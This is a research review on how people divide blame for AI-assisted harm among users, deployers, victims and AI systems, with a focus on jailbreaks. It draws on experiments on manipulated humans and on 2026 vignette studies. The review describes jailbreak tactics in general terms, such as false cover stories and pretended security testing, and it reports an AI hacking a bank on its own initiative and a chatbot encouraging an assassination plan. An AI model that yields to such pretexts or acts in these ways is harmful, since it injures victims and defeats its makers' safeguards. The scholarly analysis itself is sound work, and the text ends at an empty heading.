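# How the public assigns blame when an AI system misbehaves under user manipulation

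## The parties, the kinds of manipulation and how blame is measured

When an AI system contributes to harm, people may blame its user, the company behind it, the victim or the system itself. How they divide the blame can affect what juries decide, which laws voters support and how much a company gains by building better safeguards.

User manipulation is a deliberate effort to get an AI system to do something its maker meant it not to do. For example, a man who wants to frighten a former colleague asks a chatbot to write threatening messages, and it refuses. He tells it one false story after another about why he needs them until it writes them, and then he sends them. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model past its refusal to give harmful output.

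The man is the user here and the colleague is the victim. The company that built the underlying model is the developer, and the company that offers the chatbot to users is the deployer. One firm is often both, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had people act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Of the two companies, they asked only about the deployer, reasoning that two corporations can settle by contract how to share a loss. They also asked about the victim. In one scenario, a scammer uses Mrs. V's TikTok videos to clone a voice for a fake kidnapping, and Mr. V fails to verify the story. A juror might well hold both facts against the couple.

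### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The man with the threats had to get past a refusal, but many users who cause harm with AI do not. In an *obeyed order*, the user asks outright for something harmful and the system complies. This is misuse, the use of an AI system for a harmful purpose, but not manipulation. In a *jailbreak*, the user uses deception or repeated pressure to get a system to do something it would otherwise have refused. With a *planted instruction*, the system follows an outsider's directions, which the user never sees, and the user may end up as the victim. With an *innocent request*, the user wants something harmless, but the system chooses a harmful way to get it.

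Most of the experimental evidence concerns AI systems that obey orders, respond to innocent requests or fail by themselves. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants to read and judge short stories, called vignettes. In one version, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, the user asks it only to make money, and the system decides to hack the accounts. Participants blamed the user more in the first version and the AI more in the second. The user doesn't deceive the system in either version.

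Some researchers hold that responsibility *ought* to depend on the user's purpose as well. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024), on AI images of real people, argues that a user who intends to cause harm shares responsibility for the result. If someone types only the word "person" and gets a defamatory picture of a known individual, the remedy lies earlier, in how the system is developed, for instance in more careful filtering of the training data.

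Results about obeyed orders should not be treated as results about jailbreaks, because a jailbreak gets around a refusal, and that refusal can shift blame toward the user or the company. It is evidence that the company took some care and that the user knew he was crossing a line, but also that the company foresaw this very harm and built a safeguard that failed. When a chatbot writes threats on first request, its maker looks more careless, but the user has done less to get them. Which consideration matters more to the public is an empirical question, and it also arises in real disputes, such as the one over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

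### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to pay

Causal responsibility is how far people think someone's act or omission brought about an outcome. Blame is moral criticism of someone for a bad outcome, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Judgments of the three can differ. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story ordered the hacking, participants gave the AI an average of 62 out of 100 for causing the loss but 47 for blame.

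Martin and Cushman (2016) describe a model that divides causation into two links, one from a person to his behaviour and one from that behaviour to the outcome. In their example, a gunman named Whitman carries out a shooting that causes deaths, but if "Whitman" means only his will, one can ask whether Whitman caused the shooting. The distinction matters when one party works through another. If a jailbroken chatbot's text does damage, an observer may still feel that the text was really the user's doing.

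Nguyen and colleagues explain that liability for negligence in American law generally requires a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a close enough legal connection to the injury, and damages. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be legally at fault, be a defendant or compensate anyone. About a third of the participants in their experiment still assigned it some of the fault when they had the option.

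Researchers use "blame" in different senses. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, distinguish it from accountability, meaning who must answer for a harm legally and morally. They gave participants no definition because they wanted ordinary intuitions. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" interchangeably with legal fault, and taught participants simplified legal tests before asking for any numbers. A blame score from the first study and a fault percentage from the second therefore measure somewhat different things.

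### How people arrive at blame: the path model

AI researchers have borrowed most directly from the account of blame that the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe set out in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). They treat blame as a judgment about a person or group, which distinguishes it from anger (one can be angry at the weather) and from the judgment that an act was wrong. Blame also needs what they call warrant, meaning that a person who blames somebody has to be able to give grounds, whereas someone can call an act wrong without being able to say why. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the theory, adds that communities set the standards of evidence for blame because careless blaming harms everyone.

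In their path model, an observer checks the grounds in a certain order:

1. The observer notices an event or outcome that violates a norm.
2. The observer decides whether an agent caused it. Without an agent there may be anger or sadness, but there is nobody to blame.
3. If there is an agent, the observer judges whether the agent acted intentionally.
4. For an intentional act, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Good reasons bring blame down to a minimum and bad ones raise it to the maximum.
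5. For an unintentional one, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity).

In the company's case, the threats its chatbot wrote are clearly a norm violation. The company helped cause them by building the chatbot and releasing it to the public, though an observer might give the user's lies so much weight that the company's part seems negligible. Hardly anyone would think the company meant the chatbot to write threats, so observers would take the unintentional path. The company would struggle to deny that it was obliged to prevent the threats, because it trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, which comes close to admitting that obligation.

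The company's capacity to prevent the harm depends on the details of the jailbreak. It could have prevented the harm if the method had circulated for months and it had not acted, but perhaps not if an expert found a new method and used it the same day. A company that says "The user tricked our chatbot" is therefore mostly claiming that it could not have prevented the harm, and sometimes also denying that it caused it. This does little to remove its obligation to prevent the harm, especially if everyone in the industry expects users to try to trick chatbots.

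The user, by contrast, acted intentionally, so under the blame model, how much blame he gets depends on his reasons. A tester who jailbreaks a chatbot to report the flaw has a justification that the man who used threats lacks. How the model applies to the chatbot is less clear, because it was made for agents with intentions and obligations, and people disagree about whether a chatbot has either.

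Nguyen and colleagues turned the model into yes-or-no questions and ranked each party by the answers. A party that did not cause the harm ranks 0. A party that caused it unintentionally ranks 1 if it had neither the obligation nor the capacity to prevent it, 2 if it had one of them, and 3 if it had both. A party that caused the harm intentionally ranks 4. The jailbreaking user ranks 4 and the company ranks 3 or lower, so the user should get at least as much of the fault as the company.

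The ranks predicted which party would get more blame better than they predicted how much each would get. Among parties that caused harm unintentionally, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. All the scenarios concerned unintended harm, so the results are weak evidence about the gap between a malicious user ranked 4 and a careless company ranked 3, which is what matters in a jailbreak.

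The model does not fit victims well, because it assumes that blame starts with a violated norm, and victims usually have not violated one. In *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, Niemi and Young (2014) wrote that the cases they had studied may be exceptions to standard models of blame.

### Blame first, reasons afterwards: the culpable control model

In the path model, an observer looks at the evidence and then assigns blame. Psychologist Mark Alicke thinks the order is often reversed. In Alicke (1992), *Culpable Causation*, participants read about a speeding driver who had an accident to which other factors also contributed. They named the driver as the main cause more often when he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, even though what he meant to hide had no effect on how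 the accident happened.

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, developed this into a general account, the culpable control model. In this model, observers weigh how much control a person had over the harm, but they also react at once, favourably or unfavourably, to the people and acts involved. An unfavourable reaction leads to what Alicke calls blame validation, in which observers review the evidence in a way that favours blaming whoever repels them most or confirms their low expectations. Alicke and Rose, in *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance*, apply the model to plans that misfire. A user's failed jailbreak attempt would be one such case.

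The two models imply different strategies for the company with the jailbroken chatbot. Under the path model, the company should show that it could not have stopped this user. Under culpable control, that evidence will persuade people who already find the user loathsome, but someone who distrusts technology companies may take it as proof that the company released a product it could not control. The observer's opinion about the company's capacity to stop the user, which the path model treats as a basis for blame, would then be partly a result of blame.

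The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Malle and colleagues leave room for emotion and motivated reasoning and argue that their steps help to locate where these enter. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman's reply to them, proposes that judgments of cause and blame may adjust to each other over several rounds. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, so finding that blame and perceived causation rise together does not show which came first.

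### Four ways to put a number on blame

Researchers and pollsters collect these judgments in four main formats. Carro and Lagnado had participants rate each party separately from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and foreseeability. Nguyen and colleagues had participants divide 100% of the fault among the parties, much as a jury may have to. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. That study's scenarios involved systems that gave wrong information, with no manipulation. Opinion polls often let respondents choose only the one party they consider most responsible.

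The format used to measure blame matters a lot. A hypothetical respondent thinks the man who sent the threats deserves close to the maximum blame, the company almost as much, and the chatbot a little.

| Format | User | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scales, 0 to 100 | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Percentages that sum to 100 | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| Ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Single choice | chosen | not chosen | not chosen |

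The percentages assume that she keeps her scores in proportion, which real people may not do. If a thousand people shared her views, a poll asking who was most responsible would find that 100% chose the user and 0% the company, even though each of them gave the company 80 out of 100. Lima and colleagues had participants judge each party separately and found that they assigned high blame to both developers and users, which a single-choice question cannot show.

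Now suppose she reads that the chatbot has a name and a personality, and she raises its blame score from 30 to 80 without changing her other scores. The company's share of the blame falls from 40% to 32%, even though she blames it as much as before, because the shares must add up to 100%.

The way blame was measured may have affected the results in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024). When participants divided 100% of the blame, the company received a smaller share when the AI was described as humanlike, 23% against 29%. When a different group used separate seven-point scales, the company scored slightly higher with the humanlike AI, 6.0 against 5.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. The stories also differed, so the format may not explain all of the discrepancy, but Joo warns that the findings are sensitive to how one measures blame.

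The list of parties matters for the same reason. Joo's participants could blame the AI, the programmer, the company or the government, and in one study an AI management team, but never the user. When the answers must sum to 100, any blame that people would have given to a missing party either is not recorded or goes to a party on the list.

### No direct test of a jailbreak

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare blame for the same harm with and without a jailbreak, or with and without deception of the AI system. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. One group would read that a chatbot wrote threats when first asked, and another that it refused until the user lied to it. For now, the evidence on whether manipulation excuses an AI system or its maker is indirect.

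One large survey shows how research can miss this comparison. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, presented 960 Americans with scenarios drawn from a catalogue of the ways in which generative AI goes wrong. The researchers left out the catalogue's entry on weakness against adversarial prompting, which covers jailbreaks, because it overlapped with others, such as malicious use and failure of safety guardrails. One of the 24 scenarios still comes close to a jailbreak. In it, players of an AI adventure game trade strategies for getting it to produce sexual stories involving children. But the researchers asked how likely such events are, what might follow and who should address the harms of generative AI in general, not who was to blame for the stories.

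The nearest thing to an experiment on manipulation concerns a car. Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, showed 163 people in Britain an animated journey in a self-driving car that ends when an unspecified cyber attack makes the dashboard malfunction. Beforehand, participants saw a rating of the car's readiness for such attacks: 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of five. Afterwards they read that the company had responded well or badly. They then marked, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the company was "most to blame" for the attack. Average agreement ran from 52 to 63 after a good response and from 64 to 77 after a bad one. (These figures measure agreement with a statement, so 60 does not mean 60% of the blame.)

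Participants still blamed the company even though a hostile outsider had carried out the attack. The results also fit culpable control better than a strict reading of the path model. A bad response raised blame, although nothing the company did after the attack could have caused it. The readiness rating, which bears directly on capacity, made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence because some participants wrote that they had not understood what "cyber" meant until the attack came. Because every participant saw an attack, the experiment cannot show whether people blamed the company less than they would have for an ordinary malfunction.

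## Does manipulation excuse a person? Experiments with human agents

Psychologists and philosophers have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether manipulation excuses a person. They write stories in which one person gets another to do wrong, then ask readers how responsible each person is. None of the stories involves a chatbot or anything like one.

Manipulation in this literature differs from coercion. A bank employee who opens the vault because criminals are holding his family hostage is coerced, and he acts against his own wishes. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) describes the standard manipulation case, in which the manipulator secretly gives the victim new desires and values. The victim then does what the manipulator wanted because he now wants it too.

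People readily accept coercion as an excuse. Martin and Cushman found that people assign more punishment to someone who chooses to do the right thing and accidentally causes harm than to someone who was forced to do the same thing. Manipulation is a harder case. Under the path model, a man who kills because he wants to should get the most blame, even if someone else made him want to, because he acted intentionally and for bad reasons.

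### The tourist, the businessman and the pill

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, each with 480 American participants. They used six stories, each a chain of five events that ends in a death. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast outside a Manhattan bistro. As part of a plan to kill Cedric, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a cup of coffee. The drug makes the businessman sitting opposite Cedric desperately want to kill someone. The businessman jumps up and knocks the table over, and Cedric falls, hits his head and dies.

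In a contrasting version without a plot, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than get scalded, jumps up in order to kill Cedric. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each party was morally responsible, deserved blame, exercised free will and caused the death. The researchers averaged the four ratings into one score.

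The businessman's average responsibility rating was 5.74 when the pigeon set him off and 3.52 when the tourist drugged him. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so participants on average held him responsible in the first case and leaned toward not holding him responsible in the second. The tourist's average rating was 6.33.

A murderous tourist differs from a pigeon in many ways, and any of them might produce the excuse. Murray and Lombrozo therefore added the differences one at a time. The table gives the businessman's score before and after each addition. (The tourist and the businessman stand here for the matching characters in all six stories.)

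| Added to the tourist's part | Businessman's score without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| He is a human being, though he acts by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| He acts intentionally | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| He foresees what the businessman will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| He intends what the businessman does | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| He also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| He bypasses the businessman's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

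Scores are comparable only within a row, because the businessman's own intentions change from row to row. For example, he acts by accident in the top row and means to kill in the bottom three. Whether the tourist was human, acted intentionally or had foresight made no significant difference to the businessman's score. The tourist's intending the businessman's act and his intending the death each lowered the score somewhat, but only bypassing took it below the midpoint.

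Bypassing means getting someone to act by going around his normal deliberation and desires, for instance with a drug or a subliminal signal. In the comparison story, the tourist wants Cedric dead just as much, but he drops a nut, knowing that the businessman will choose to kill rather than get scalded. Participants held the businessman almost as responsible as the tourist (5.42 against 5.90), so a victim manipulated through his own reasoning keeps most of the responsibility.

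Some of the apparent effect of manipulation is more general, because two people who intend the same death seem to reduce each other's responsibility whether or not one is manipulating the other. In three of the experiments, participants also rated the tourist as less responsible when the businessman killed more deliberately, although the businessman acted later and could not have influenced him. The tourist's part lowered the businessman's score significantly more than the businessman's part lowered the tourist's only when the story included bypassing.

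Murray and Lombrozo explain these results by how firmly an outcome depends on each person's mind. If the wind had carried the pill away, the tourist would have tried something else, so Cedric's death depended on what the tourist wanted across a wide range of circumstances. The more it depended on the tourist, the less it depended on the businessman. This explanation fits the ratings well, but Murray and Lombrozo proposed it after seeing them and did not ask participants what would have happened if circumstances had been different.

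### Hungry workers and a government's plan

The smaller effect, which comes from the manipulator's intentions alone, is closer to everyday life than mind-controlling drugs are. Phillips and Shaw studied it in *Manipulating morality* with a story about a government that destroys its own country's farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers hear that a village has food to spare, and they raid it and kill innocent people. Some participants read that the government had planned the raid from the start, and others read that it had destroyed the food by mistake. In both versions, the workers are equally hungry and know nothing of any plan. Average agreement that the workers should be blamed was lower when the government had planned the raid (4.35) than when it had not (5.32).

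In a follow-up with 334 participants, the government had a plan in both versions, and the only difference was whether the workers raided the village it intended or a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for raiding the intended village (3.89) than a different one (4.27), while blame for the government stayed at about 6. The difference is small, but it is hard to explain except by whether the workers did what the government wanted.

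Phillips and Shaw used four different stories to test whether the workers get less blame because the blame shifts to the government. Condemnation of the manipulator did not account for the drop, but agreement that the manipulator had *made* the others act accounted for part of it. In the last study, participants did not think the hardship itself had put more pressure on the workers when someone had planned it. They seem to have seen the government as controlling the workers from a distance.

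The statistics behind this finding show which judgments are correlated, but they are weaker evidence of which comes first. Still, the finding is evidence against treating blame as a fixed amount that must all be assigned, as studies do when they require participants to divide 100% of it.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In 2008, Lagnado and Channon told participants about a wife who gives her sick husband an overdose and then calls an ambulance, and about an ambulance centre that ignores the call. Participants did not blame the centre less when the overdose was deliberate. Phillips and Shaw point out that the wife wanted her husband dead but did not plan for the centre to ignore her. The government, by contrast, wanted the workers to do exactly what they did. Apparently, manipulation reduces a person's blame only if the manipulator intends that person's act.

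American law has recognised a related excuse, entrapment, since *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). It applies when a government agent induces someone to commit a crime that he would not otherwise have committed. Courts have mostly asked whether the defendant was already disposed to crime and how strong the temptation was. Phillips and Shaw's results suggest that jurors may also care whether the agent meant the crime to happen.

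### Whether it matters how someone became bad

Philosophers have been more interested in manipulation that shapes a person's whole character than in short-term influences such as drugs and famines, because of what they call the manipulation argument. The first premise is that a thoroughly manipulated person is not responsible for what he does. The second is that he is no different, in any way that matters, from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature settle every action in advance. If both premises are true, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

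Sripada tested a case that shows how the argument works. Dr. Z, an expert at indoctrination, hates Mrs. White. He takes a baby, Bill, from an orphanage and scripts his upbringing so that Bill will want her dead. As an adult, Bill thinks it over calmly, kills her and wholeheartedly approves of what he has done. Philosophers who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism have two replies. The hard-line reply is that Bill is responsible. The soft-line reply is that he is not, but for a reason that does not apply to ordinary people, such as damage to his ability to judge.

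Half of Sripada's 240 participants read that story. The other half read that another family had adopted Bill at the last minute and that he had come to hate Mrs. White by pure chance. Participants rated the manipulated Bill as less free and less responsible, though on average they still leaned towards holding him morally responsible. Two beliefs accounted for 82% of the difference: that Dr. Z had kept Bill misinformed, and that the killing did not reflect who Bill was "deep down inside". Sripada took this as support for the soft-line reply.

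In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson agrees that manipulation lowers responsibility but disputes that explanation of why, based on his own study. He argues that people mostly respond to the thought that something outside Bill's control ultimately explains the killing. On his account, participants who say that the real Bill did not want to kill are largely expressing that thought.

If manipulation excuses people because it suppresses their true self, it should excuse them less when they had no earlier self to suppress. Cova tested this in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start* with a Zygote case, named after a thought experiment by Alfred Mele. A goddess who can foresee the future creates an embryo, knowing for certain that it will grow into a man who, at thirty, will kill his aunt to inherit early. She never interferes again. The man grows up as rational and self-controlled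 as anyone else, and he deliberates for a long time before killing his aunt.

In Cova's first study, 88% of participants who read about a man the goddess had created held him responsible for what he did. Some read that he killed someone, and others that he founded a homeless shelter. Participants rated the killer's responsibility at 1.90 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 2.73 for a killer she had not created. In the second study, the man keeps or returns a lost wallet, and 78% held him responsible. Cova found a small drop in responsibility for keeping the wallet, but only after adding a comparison story with no goddess at all. There was no reliable drop for good deeds in either study. Cova had predicted this, because people more easily believe that good acts come from a person's true self.

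In contrast, Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, concluded from three experiments that ordinary people are, to some extent, "historicists", meaning they think responsibility depends partly on how someone came to have her values. They drew on another of Mele's cases, which De Marco and Cyr (2024) retell in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of a killer, and the next day she kills a neighbour. In one experiment, 58% of participants disagreed that a manipulated Sally was morally responsible, compared with about 3% for a Sally who had become cruel without anyone's interference.

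Differences between the stories explain most of the conflict. Sally had a good character, and someone overwrote it in one night. Bill had no earlier character for Dr. Z to erase, though a reader may imagine one, and the man the goddess created clearly had none. Manipulation seems to excuse a person most when an outsider suddenly replaces the character they already had. A study by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo summarise, is consistent with this. He compared direct implantation of desires, genetic programming, cultural training and plain determinism, and only deliberate, direct manipulation brought the average rating below the midpoint. Participants may also have excused Sally partly as a reward for her past, because she had worked at being good and the Sally in the comparison story had not.

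Feltz's study also bears on the dispute over whether the excuse comes from the bypassing or from the manipulator. De Marco and Cyr imagine a woman who is as sweet as Sally until a strange natural force transforms her in the same way. If bypassing is what matters, she has the same excuse as Sally. Feltz found that a brain tumour lowered the responsibility people assigned, but significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. People therefore seem to respond to both the bypassing and the manipulator.

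Philosophers have not settled whether manipulation should affect how much we blame a person. Cyr, in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, argues that nobody chooses the character he starts out with, and that a manipulated person is not relevantly different. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* likewise argues that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her responsibility.

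### From manipulated people to manipulated machines

A jailbroken chatbot meets some of the conditions for the excuse better than it meets others. If it refused before it gave in, it has something like Sally's earlier good character. An observer who sees the refusal may think that the threats it finally wrote do not reflect what it is "really" like. A chatbot that writes threats on the first request gives observers no such evidence. The user also got the threatening messages he wanted, just as the government got the result it planned when the workers raided the right village. People should therefore tend to see him as having made the chatbot write the messages.

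Bypassing is more doubtful, because the man who told the chatbot false stories about why he needed the messages was giving it false reasons, not going around whatever it uses for reasoning. That makes him more like the tourist with the nut than the tourist with the pill. A person in the chatbot's place could still plead ignorance, but only to the extent that the story was believable. A jailbreak made of a meaningless string of characters would be closer to the pill, because nothing in it could count as a reason to comply.

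Also, manipulation can excuse only an agent that people would otherwise hold responsible. In some versions of Murray and Lombrozo's first experiment, an animal, an object or a robot replaced the businessman and did its part by accident. These replacements scored 2.61 when nobody had planned the death and 2.06 when a manipulator had. The score fell by about half a point, compared with more than two points for humans. Observers who see a chatbot as only a tool will probably see just as little to excuse. Others credit AI systems with intentions, and Carro and Lagnado have compared how people judge humans and AI systems that follow the same instructions.

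Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, goes further and argues that machines have a permanent excuse. He says a responsible agent must control its actions, intend them, and know what harm will follow. He grants that a machine might have intentions and knowledge in much the way a company does, but he thinks it lacks control because its designers settled its goals and how it chooses among actions. He likens this to covert manipulation, in which a person acts on beliefs and desires that someone else planted.

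Courtenage considers several ways a machine might still be responsible for what it does. He argues that adding randomness does not help, because the designers chose to include it and to have the machine follow it. Letting the machine rewrite its own code does not help either, since it would judge each change by the standards of its original design. He thinks companies can be responsible even though they also have designers, because their human members bring their own wills. The one exception he allows for machines is one with a very general design. A robot built only to make people happy, and left to learn how, might be free enough to be responsible, though he does not say how general the design would have to be.

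If Courtenage is right, a jailbreak gives a chatbot no additional excuse. A chatbot that writes threats immediately would be no more responsible than one that refuses until the user lies to it. This would surprise anyone who thinks that knowing a chatbot was manipulated helps us judge a particular case.

The argument also conflicts with what ordinary people think, at least about humans. In Cova's experiment, a goddess created a man knowing exactly what he would do, and more than three-quarters of participants still held him responsible. This is not a perfect test, because the man was human and grew up normally, whereas a developer trains a system for a purpose and can retrain it. But in Murray and Lombrozo's experiments, participants did not hold the businessman any less responsible when the tourist merely foresaw his act, and a developer who foresees jailbreaks without wanting them is in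 a similar position. The developer in the example is in one respect less of a manipulator than the tourist, because it trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, so the threats went against its plan.

If manipulation excuses anyone, it excuses only whoever was manipulated. Nobody drugged or deceived the company's engineers when they decided which safeguards to build and when to release the chatbot. Suppose the businessman had been Cedric's bodyguard, and the firm supplying him knew people were slipping drugs into bodyguards' coffee. The pill might excuse the bodyguard, but not the firm's failure to warn him. None of these experiments includes anyone in the firm's position, so they cannot show how much people would blame it. Phillips and Shaw's results do suggest that people can excuse one party without changing how much they blame another. Courtenage excuses the machine but leaves open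 who is responsible instead.

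## The bank-hacking experiments of 2026

In March 2026, Carro and Lagnado published five online experiments in which people judged a user and an AI system that had both contributed to a crime. The user never deceives the system, so the results provide a baseline for studying how deception might change these judgments.

All five experiments use versions of one story. In most of them, a powerful AI system with millions of users hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. The user is a man named Henry Brown. Participants rated each party's causal role, blame and foresight from 0 to 100. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution.

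In Study 1, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. When they explained their ratings, they mentioned intent and foresight most often (26% of responses), then autonomy (20%) and norm violations (18%).

### Who chose the crime

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided for itself. Between 52 and 56 people read each of three versions. In the first, Brown orders the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In the second, he asks only for money, as in Study 1. In the third, he makes no request but tells the AI that he has promising political projects and wants to fund a campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank for its own benefit.

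| Version | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Foresight: user | Foresight: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 | 81 | 52 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 42 | 69 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 | 41 | 69 |

Whoever chose the crime got most of the blame. When the AI chose to hack the bank, it made no difference to the blame whether it was trying to help Brown or to gain power. This is surprising, because seeking power sounds much more sinister than taking a vague request too far.

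Brown's score of 49 in the last version is also odd, since he only talked about his ambitions. Asking people how much blame he deserved may have suggested that he deserved some. The ratings had a standard deviation of 35 points, so some people probably blamed him heavily while others hardly blamed him at all.

Some of the 37 points of extra blame may come from the wording of the stories rather than from the order to hack. The story introduces Brown as "a malicious user" when he orders the hack, but as "a user" when he asks for money.

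Participants rated the AI's foresight at 52 when it obeyed an order to hack the bank and 69 when it came up with the idea. Yet an AI told to hack a bank should easily foresee that the bank will lose money. Participants apparently judged how much the AI understood by how much it had decided. If so, people might credit a chatbot that first refuses a harmful request with more understanding than one that complies immediately, because refusing is also a decision.

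### Obedience excuses a machine more than a person

Participants blamed the AI 27 points less when it carried out Brown's order than when it chose the hack itself. People might be equally lenient toward a human who obeys, so Study 3 swapped the roles. About 160 new participants read that Brown had hacked the bank after the AI gave him instructions. In one version, a "rogue" AI orders him to infiltrate the accounts. In the other, the AI tells him only to make money, and he decides to hack. In both, the AI wants to fund its own political campaign.

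An AI leading a human into crime is less far-fetched than the campaign makes it sound. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged him in the same way would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

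Combining Studies 2 and 3 gives a blame score for a human and for an AI in each of four roles.

| Role | Blame when a human does it | Blame when an AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks because the other ordered it | 87 | 47 |
| Only asks the other for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

Obeying an order reduced blame by 7 points for a human and 27 points for the AI. The human scores are close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for them to differ, so these figures may exaggerate the contrast. The two studies also used separate groups of people, and those in Study 3 were about seven years older on average. Still, the 40-point gap in blame between a human and an AI that obey the same order is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

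Participants blamed the AI less than the human in every role, so only part of that gap comes from obedience. In the three roles where the AI was not carrying out an order to hack, the difference was between 20 and 30 points. Obedience therefore seems to account for roughly 10 to 20 points of extra leniency toward the AI.

Following orders is a poor excuse when one human gives them to another. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) told 90 people in Britain about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack Veronica. She dies of her injuries, and Ben says at his trial that he would not have attacked her without Adam's instructions. Participants blamed Ben more than Adam, 91 against 83. The difference was not significant in a follow-up with 99 people, but Ben still did not get less blame than Adam. In contrast, when Brown orders an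 AI to hack a bank, Brown gets 40 points more blame than the AI.

Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference to autonomy. Ben could have refused, and his decision to go along suggests he shared Adam's intention. People may think an obedient AI had no real choice. This explanation fits the culpable control model, but the experiments did not ask participants how much control they thought the AI had, so it remains a plausible guess.

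Other experiments suggest that the leniency is not automatic. In *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 people across three studies judged humans and machines that contributed independently to harm in driving, medicine and military decisions. Breaking a norm raised blame for the machines about as much as for the humans. Neither took orders from the other, so the result is consistent with the idea that obeying orders reduces blame especially for machines. It fits less well with the finding that participants blamed an AI 20 points less than Brown for choosing the same hack.

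Research on cars points the other way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that almost 5,000 people considered accidents in which a human and a car shared the driving and both made mistakes, and they blamed the human more. Whether people blame machines less than humans seems to depend on the kind of task and on how humans and machines share control.

People who order a crime seem to escape little blame by giving the order to an AI instead of a person. Brown's blame for ordering the AI to hack was 87, and Adam's for ordering Ben to attack was 83, although the crimes are too different for a close comparison. People may nonetheless feel freer to ask machines for dishonest help. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which people instructed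 both a language model and a human to act for them in a die-rolling task and a tax game. The researchers found some evidence that people's intentions were less honest when they instructed the model.

### Obedience is not deception

In these stories, Brown tells the AI to infiltrate the bank and it does, so it knows what it is doing, insofar as an AI can know anything. Jailbreaks often work by hiding this kind of information. For example, Brown might say that the bank has hired him to test its security, and the AI would then be doing nothing wrong, going by what he told it.

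When a human acts, the law treats the two situations very differently. Krook discusses AI agents that hire people through online platforms for small physical jobs, some of which may be part of a crime. He argues that a hired helper's liability would probably depend on what the helper knew, under the innocent agent principle. A courier who unknowingly carries stolen goods generally has a defence, but one who knows they are stolen does not, even if he was following instructions.

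Ignorance, then, excuses humans much more than obedience does. The experiments on manipulated people also suggest that an excuse depends on how someone was led to act, not only on whether another person wanted the result. People already accept obedience as a substantial excuse for machines, and it is unclear how much more they would excuse a machine that had been deceived. The AI that obeyed Brown had a blame score of 47, so the score could still fall further.

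A jailbreak could also make obedience a weaker excuse. If people are lenient toward an obedient AI because they think it has no choice, its refusal of Brown's first request would show them that it does. Participants might then judge it more like Ben, who could have refused but did not.

### A developer that ignored or skipped safety tests

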